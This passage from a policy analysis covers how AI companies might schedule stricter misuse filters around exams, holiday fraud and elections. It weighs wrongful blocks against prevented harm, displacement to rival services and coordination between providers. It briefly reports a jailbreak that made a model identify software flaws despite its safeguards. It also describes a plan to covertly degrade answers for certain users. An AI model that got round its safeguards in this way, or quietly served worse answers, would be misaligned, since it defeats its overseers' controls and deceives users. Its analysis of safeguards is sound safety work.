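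A company that knows more about its accounts can tighten the filter only where the risk is high. Anthropic says it already considers signs of an account's trustworthiness when trying to block fewer legitimate requests. Suppose new accounts on the invented service send 10 percent of the legitimate requests but 70 percent of the harmful ones. Applying the stricter setting only to new accounts, rather than to all accounts, would stop 245 more harmful requests in the fortnight instead of 350, and wrongly block 126,000 legitimate ones instead of 1.26 million. At 35 percent displacement, the number of wrongful blocks per prevented act would fall from 5,500 to about 800. The main risk is that offenders buy or steal older accounts.

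A block can also be milder than a refusal, as when Fable 5's safeguards pass a request to a weaker model. If a weaker answer is a fifth as bad for an honest user as a refusal, 5,500 such blocks are as bad as 1,100 refusals. Switching to a weaker model works against misuse that requires the strongest model, such as some hacking, but not against scam emails, which the weaker model can write just as well.

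### Set the lead time and the taper

The company needs a long private preparation period and a short public notice period. Preparation gives it time to collect baseline data and train reviewers, but a long public notice lets offenders act early, as when volunteers copied Civitai's models during its notice period. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI companies, recommends written response plans and tested procedures for escalating problems. It includes no data on how much these help, but reviewers need to be trained before the crackdown begins.

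It helps to run the stricter filter beforehand without blocking anything, recording what it would have blocked. Anthropic tested its two-stage system this way. A week of this on our service would show whether the filter's error rate really is 1 percent, and the records would provide a baseline.

When a crackdown ends, each step in relaxing the safeguards should last about a week. At 100 harmful attempts a day, a week normally brings 700, and chance alone usually changes that total by no more than about 50. A 10 percent rebound would add 70, enough to stand out. Over two days, the same rebound would add 20 to an expected 200, which is within ordinary variation. Facebook's steps in December 2020 were probably too short to distinguish a rebound from chance.

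A company can also taper by making the filter more precise instead of looser. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August a retrained filter cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent, while still diverting work such as virology and molecular design. If our service could remove 85 percent of its extra wrongful blocks without losing any extra catches, the daily increase would fall from 90,000 to 13,500, and it might keep the stricter setting for good. But Anthropic's improvement took several weeks, so a company with a two-week window should expect to have a similar improvement ready for the next window.

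### Decide what to announce

For exam cheating, the company can publish the full schedule, because students can't cheat early. For fraud, it is better to announce that checks will be stricter during the holiday season but keep the exact dates private. For elections, the company can announce a new rule on the day it takes effect, so that propagandists have no time to generate material in advance.

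The Belgian and Rajasthan studies support this kind of partial secrecy, but it will probably be less effective online because a fraudster can send a test request every hour, whereas a driver learns where the police are by encountering them. The company should therefore expect offenders to notice a change of setting on the first day.

A company could also try to hide the blocks. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to make the model less effective for people developing competing models, without telling them. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, which would be about 3,000 requests a day on a service that gets 10 million. An offender who doesn't know that the answers are worse has no reason to wait or switch tools. But honest users caught by mistake don't know either, so they can't complain or try another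 tool, and the company loses one of its few signs that the filter is wrong. For most misuse, it seems better to hide how the filter works but tell people when it blocks them.

### Agree common dates with other providers

If the invented service's closest rivals tighten their safeguards on the same day, the share of acts that move to another service might fall from 25 percent to 5 percent. The window would then prevent 333 acts of cheating instead of 263, and 158 acts of fraud instead of 88. The gain for fraud would be smaller if some of the people who would otherwise have switched services decided to wait until the window ended.

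China's exam closures are the best precedent for scheduling safeguards, although nobody has measured their effect. In other countries, existing arrangements address different risks. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients can use the information only for safety and security. The members deliberately kept the agreement narrow, and it doesn't cover a shared calendar of safeguards against exam cheating or holiday fraud. xAI, which makes Grok, and all Chinese developers are outside the group, though the Forum's *Progress Update* describes plans to try sharing with other companies.

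There is demand for broader information sharing. In March 2026, Warner (2026) asked AI companies to start sharing information about manipulated content before the midterms. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) reports that platform safety workers wanted platforms to send each other live warnings. For scams, they also wanted banks, telephone companies and the police to take part.

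Which companies need to join a schedule depends on the misuse. For sexual deepfakes, a schedule among chatbot companies would miss much of the supply. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces how models pass from developers to distribution sites, then to people who modify them and build apps. It identifies the developers and distribution sites as the bottlenecks. For hacking, the planner should check what rivals' models can already do. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic investigated and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Blocking the technique on Fable 5 alone would therefore have moved the work to other models rather than prevented it. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.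 Its first criterion is how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than widely available tools already allow.

A joint promise does little if nobody can check whether it is kept. In February 2024, 27 companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a set of eight voluntary commitments that lasted a year. It set no agreed measures and provided for no independent audit. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85 percent of the signatories answered a senator's questions, but fewer than half sent a progress report to the accord's own website. Across three chances to report, companies reported on about two-thirds of the commitments on average.

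Stability AI gave the Brennan Center no concrete example of its work with the rest of the industry, yet tests by Greene and colleagues show that its image generator had become far stricter just before the vote. A company that reports little may therefore still have acted. A better agreement would specify the features, the starting hour and the figures that each company will publish. Competitors that agree to restrict their products together need legal advice, since competition law limits such agreements.

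### Fix the outside measures

The company should choose its measures before it announces anything, and check that those measures could detect an effect of the expected size. Suppose the invented service operates in a country where banks receive 50,000 scam reports a fortnight. Chance could move that total by about 450 in either direction, so the total can't show whether one company prevented 88 acts of fraud. If several companies tightened their safeguards together, the change might be large enough to see.

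The service's own records have the same weakness as Anthropic's election sample, because a random 1 percent of the service's traffic would contain only one harmful request a day. The service should therefore run its measuring filter on all traffic.

Repeated outside tests, like those of Ahmed and Doyle, can show whether the substitutes are getting worse or better. They help predict displacement but don't measure it. A planner could pay an outside group to run such tests before, during and after the window, repeating them several times in each period to allow for chance.

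Wrongful blocks need a separate test. For its election safeguards, Anthropic matched 300 harmful prompts with 300 legitimate ones, a sensible way to detect a filter that blocks too much. But 300 legitimate prompts are too few to measure small error rates. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate prompts, a tester should expect 0.3 wrongful blocks, and at 1 percent only 3. With 10,000 legitimate prompts, the expected numbers would be 10 and 100.

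### Write the rule for stopping or keeping the measures

The service might schedule the stricter setting to end on day 14 unless harmful attempts averaged more than 130 a day during the previous week. A named executive outside the growth and policy teams could extend it by a week at a time, but would have to publish the reason. After three extensions, the company would have to either end the setting or propose making it permanent, with an estimate of the yearly burden on users. If attempts exceeded 150 a day for two consecutive days in the month after the setting ended, it would return automatically.

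The figures are invented, but three features of the rule come from Facebook's experience after the 2020 election. The rule counts attempts instead of successes, takes the decision away from people who have a reason to want the measures gone, and sets in advance the conditions for restarting them. The reason for counting attempts is arithmetic and applies to any filter, but the lesson about motives comes from one company in an unusual crisis and may not apply everywhere.

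### Permanent safeguards, surges and the charge of show

Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* argues for permanent safeguards because temporary election measures have missed critical moments outside their dates. It recommends that companies make election work part of normal operations, with steady staffing. The argument is persuasive for staff, because a permanent team of investigators blocks few people by mistake and can catch operations that start months early, such as the Iranian network of invented journalists. It is weaker for strict filters, because permanent ones would block honest users by mistake every day.

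Defenders of surges therefore have a good point about users. But a stricter filter can waste reviewers' time, which weakens the defenders' other argument, that a surge makes the best use of a limited number of reviewers. Under the normal setting, our service blocks about 10,000 requests a day, and one in 170 is harmful. Under the stricter setting, it blocks 100,000, and fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. If a reviewer can check 500 requests a day, checking every blocked request would take 200 reviewers instead of 20.

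Temporarily adding staff without changing the filter avoids that problem, but the company has to find the people. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. A company can do that more easily for a month before a launch than for every election in the world.

Critics suspect much of this is for show. Free Press' *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* criticizes companies for making vague promises every election cycle and then not fully keeping them. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their first election war rooms in 2026, according to 陈 (2026) in *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息*. Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, calls the practice an old playbook and asks whether it is working.

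The companies have not published enough to answer him. Anthropic's statement that misuse remained rare would be true even if its war room had achieved nothing. Police crackdowns depend on publicity, so publicity isn't a sign of insincerity, but people can test a filter in seconds and won't be fooled by a threat that changes nothing. A company could answer the critics by publishing, before the window, what will change and which result would count as failure. Until more companies do that, the charge is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it goes too far if it means that the measures did nothing.

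On balance, permanent safeguards seem right for fraud and sexual deepfakes, because these can hurt people on any day, as long as the filters' error rates are tolerable. Short closures suit exams. Elections need a permanent team and a few rules that tighten for several months, which is longer than most companies have chosen.

### Time and displacement in a misuse safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes this definition from a British defence standard and applies it to misuse. The time of year is part of the environment, since a filter that is good enough in March may not be during exam week.

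The most detailed example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, concerns a large-scale harm that a beginner could cause only after weeks of work. The developer in this example pays testers to get past the AI assistant's safeguards and measures how long it takes them. It then estimates yearly risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. It subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant to find how much the assistant adds.

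The calculation assumes that attempts occur evenly throughout the year, so a planner would have to account for when they occur. Suppose the limit for the hypothetical service is 700 successful harmful requests in any fortnight. Normally, 560 of 1,400 attempts succeed each fortnight. During one event a year, attempts triple.

| Fortnight | Attempts | Successes, normal filters | Successes, stricter filters during the event |
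|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,400 | 560 | 560 |
| Event | 4,200 | 1,680 | 630 |
| After the event, if nobody waits | 1,400 | 560 | 560 |
| After the event, if half of the blocked acts succeed later | More than 1,400 | Not applicable | 1,085 |

With normal filters, successful acts average about 603 a fortnight over the year, so an argument based on the average would pass even though the event fortnight is far over the limit. Stricter filters reduce the event fortnight's total to 630 by stopping 1,050 acts. If half of those acts succeed in the following fortnight, that fortnight's total is 1,085. A safety case for a temporary measure therefore has to cover the weeks before and after it.

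Response times need to change too. The example gives the developer up to a month to bring rising risk back under control, which is longer than our whole window. In its simulation, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after someone finds a jailbreak that works on everything, because each attempt is slow, whereas an exam cheat needs a few minutes. The example also includes daily filter updates, which would help, but it leaves harms that happen quickly as an open problem.

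The calculation already accounts for venue displacement, because the "world without the assistant" contains rival services and open-weight models. The better those are, the less extra risk any one assistant adds. But ten companies with equally permissive models could each correctly show that their own model adds almost no risk, since people could get the same help from the other nine, even though all ten together make the harm much easier. Companies that agree on common dates should therefore also write a joint safety case, which compares the current world with one where they all tighten their safeguards at once.

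### Signs that the schedule is failing

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts rise between the announcement and the start | Offenders had too much notice | Start on the day of the announcement |
| Attempts rise just after the end | Offenders waited, or the misuse is still useful | Restore the measures, and consider permanent ones if it happens again |
| Misuse grows on other services when the window opens, but not in a control country | The substitutes are too good | Bring those services into the schedule, or stop closing this feature |
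| User complaints rise much faster than harmful requests blocked | The filter is too broad | Limit it to riskier accounts, or return to the normal setting |
| The end date passes repeatedly without new evidence of danger | Nobody dares to end the measure | Lift it in a random selection of regions and compare |

Complaints are a poor guide to how many people a filter has harmed. If one wrongly blocked request in 1,000 leads to a complaint, the extra 90,000 a day produce only 90 complaints, which a manager may reasonably accept for the sake of safety. The company should estimate the number of wrongly blocked requests from a sample of all blocked requests, and use complaints mainly to find out which kinds of work the filter disrupts.

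The hardest failure to notice is a safeguard that stays in place because nobody dares to end it, since keeping it looks like caution. A manager who switches off a filter will get the blame for the next scam, while the people whose requests it blocked are scattered and mostly don't complain. Removing the filter in a few regions first would test whether it is still needed, so that no single manager has to guess.
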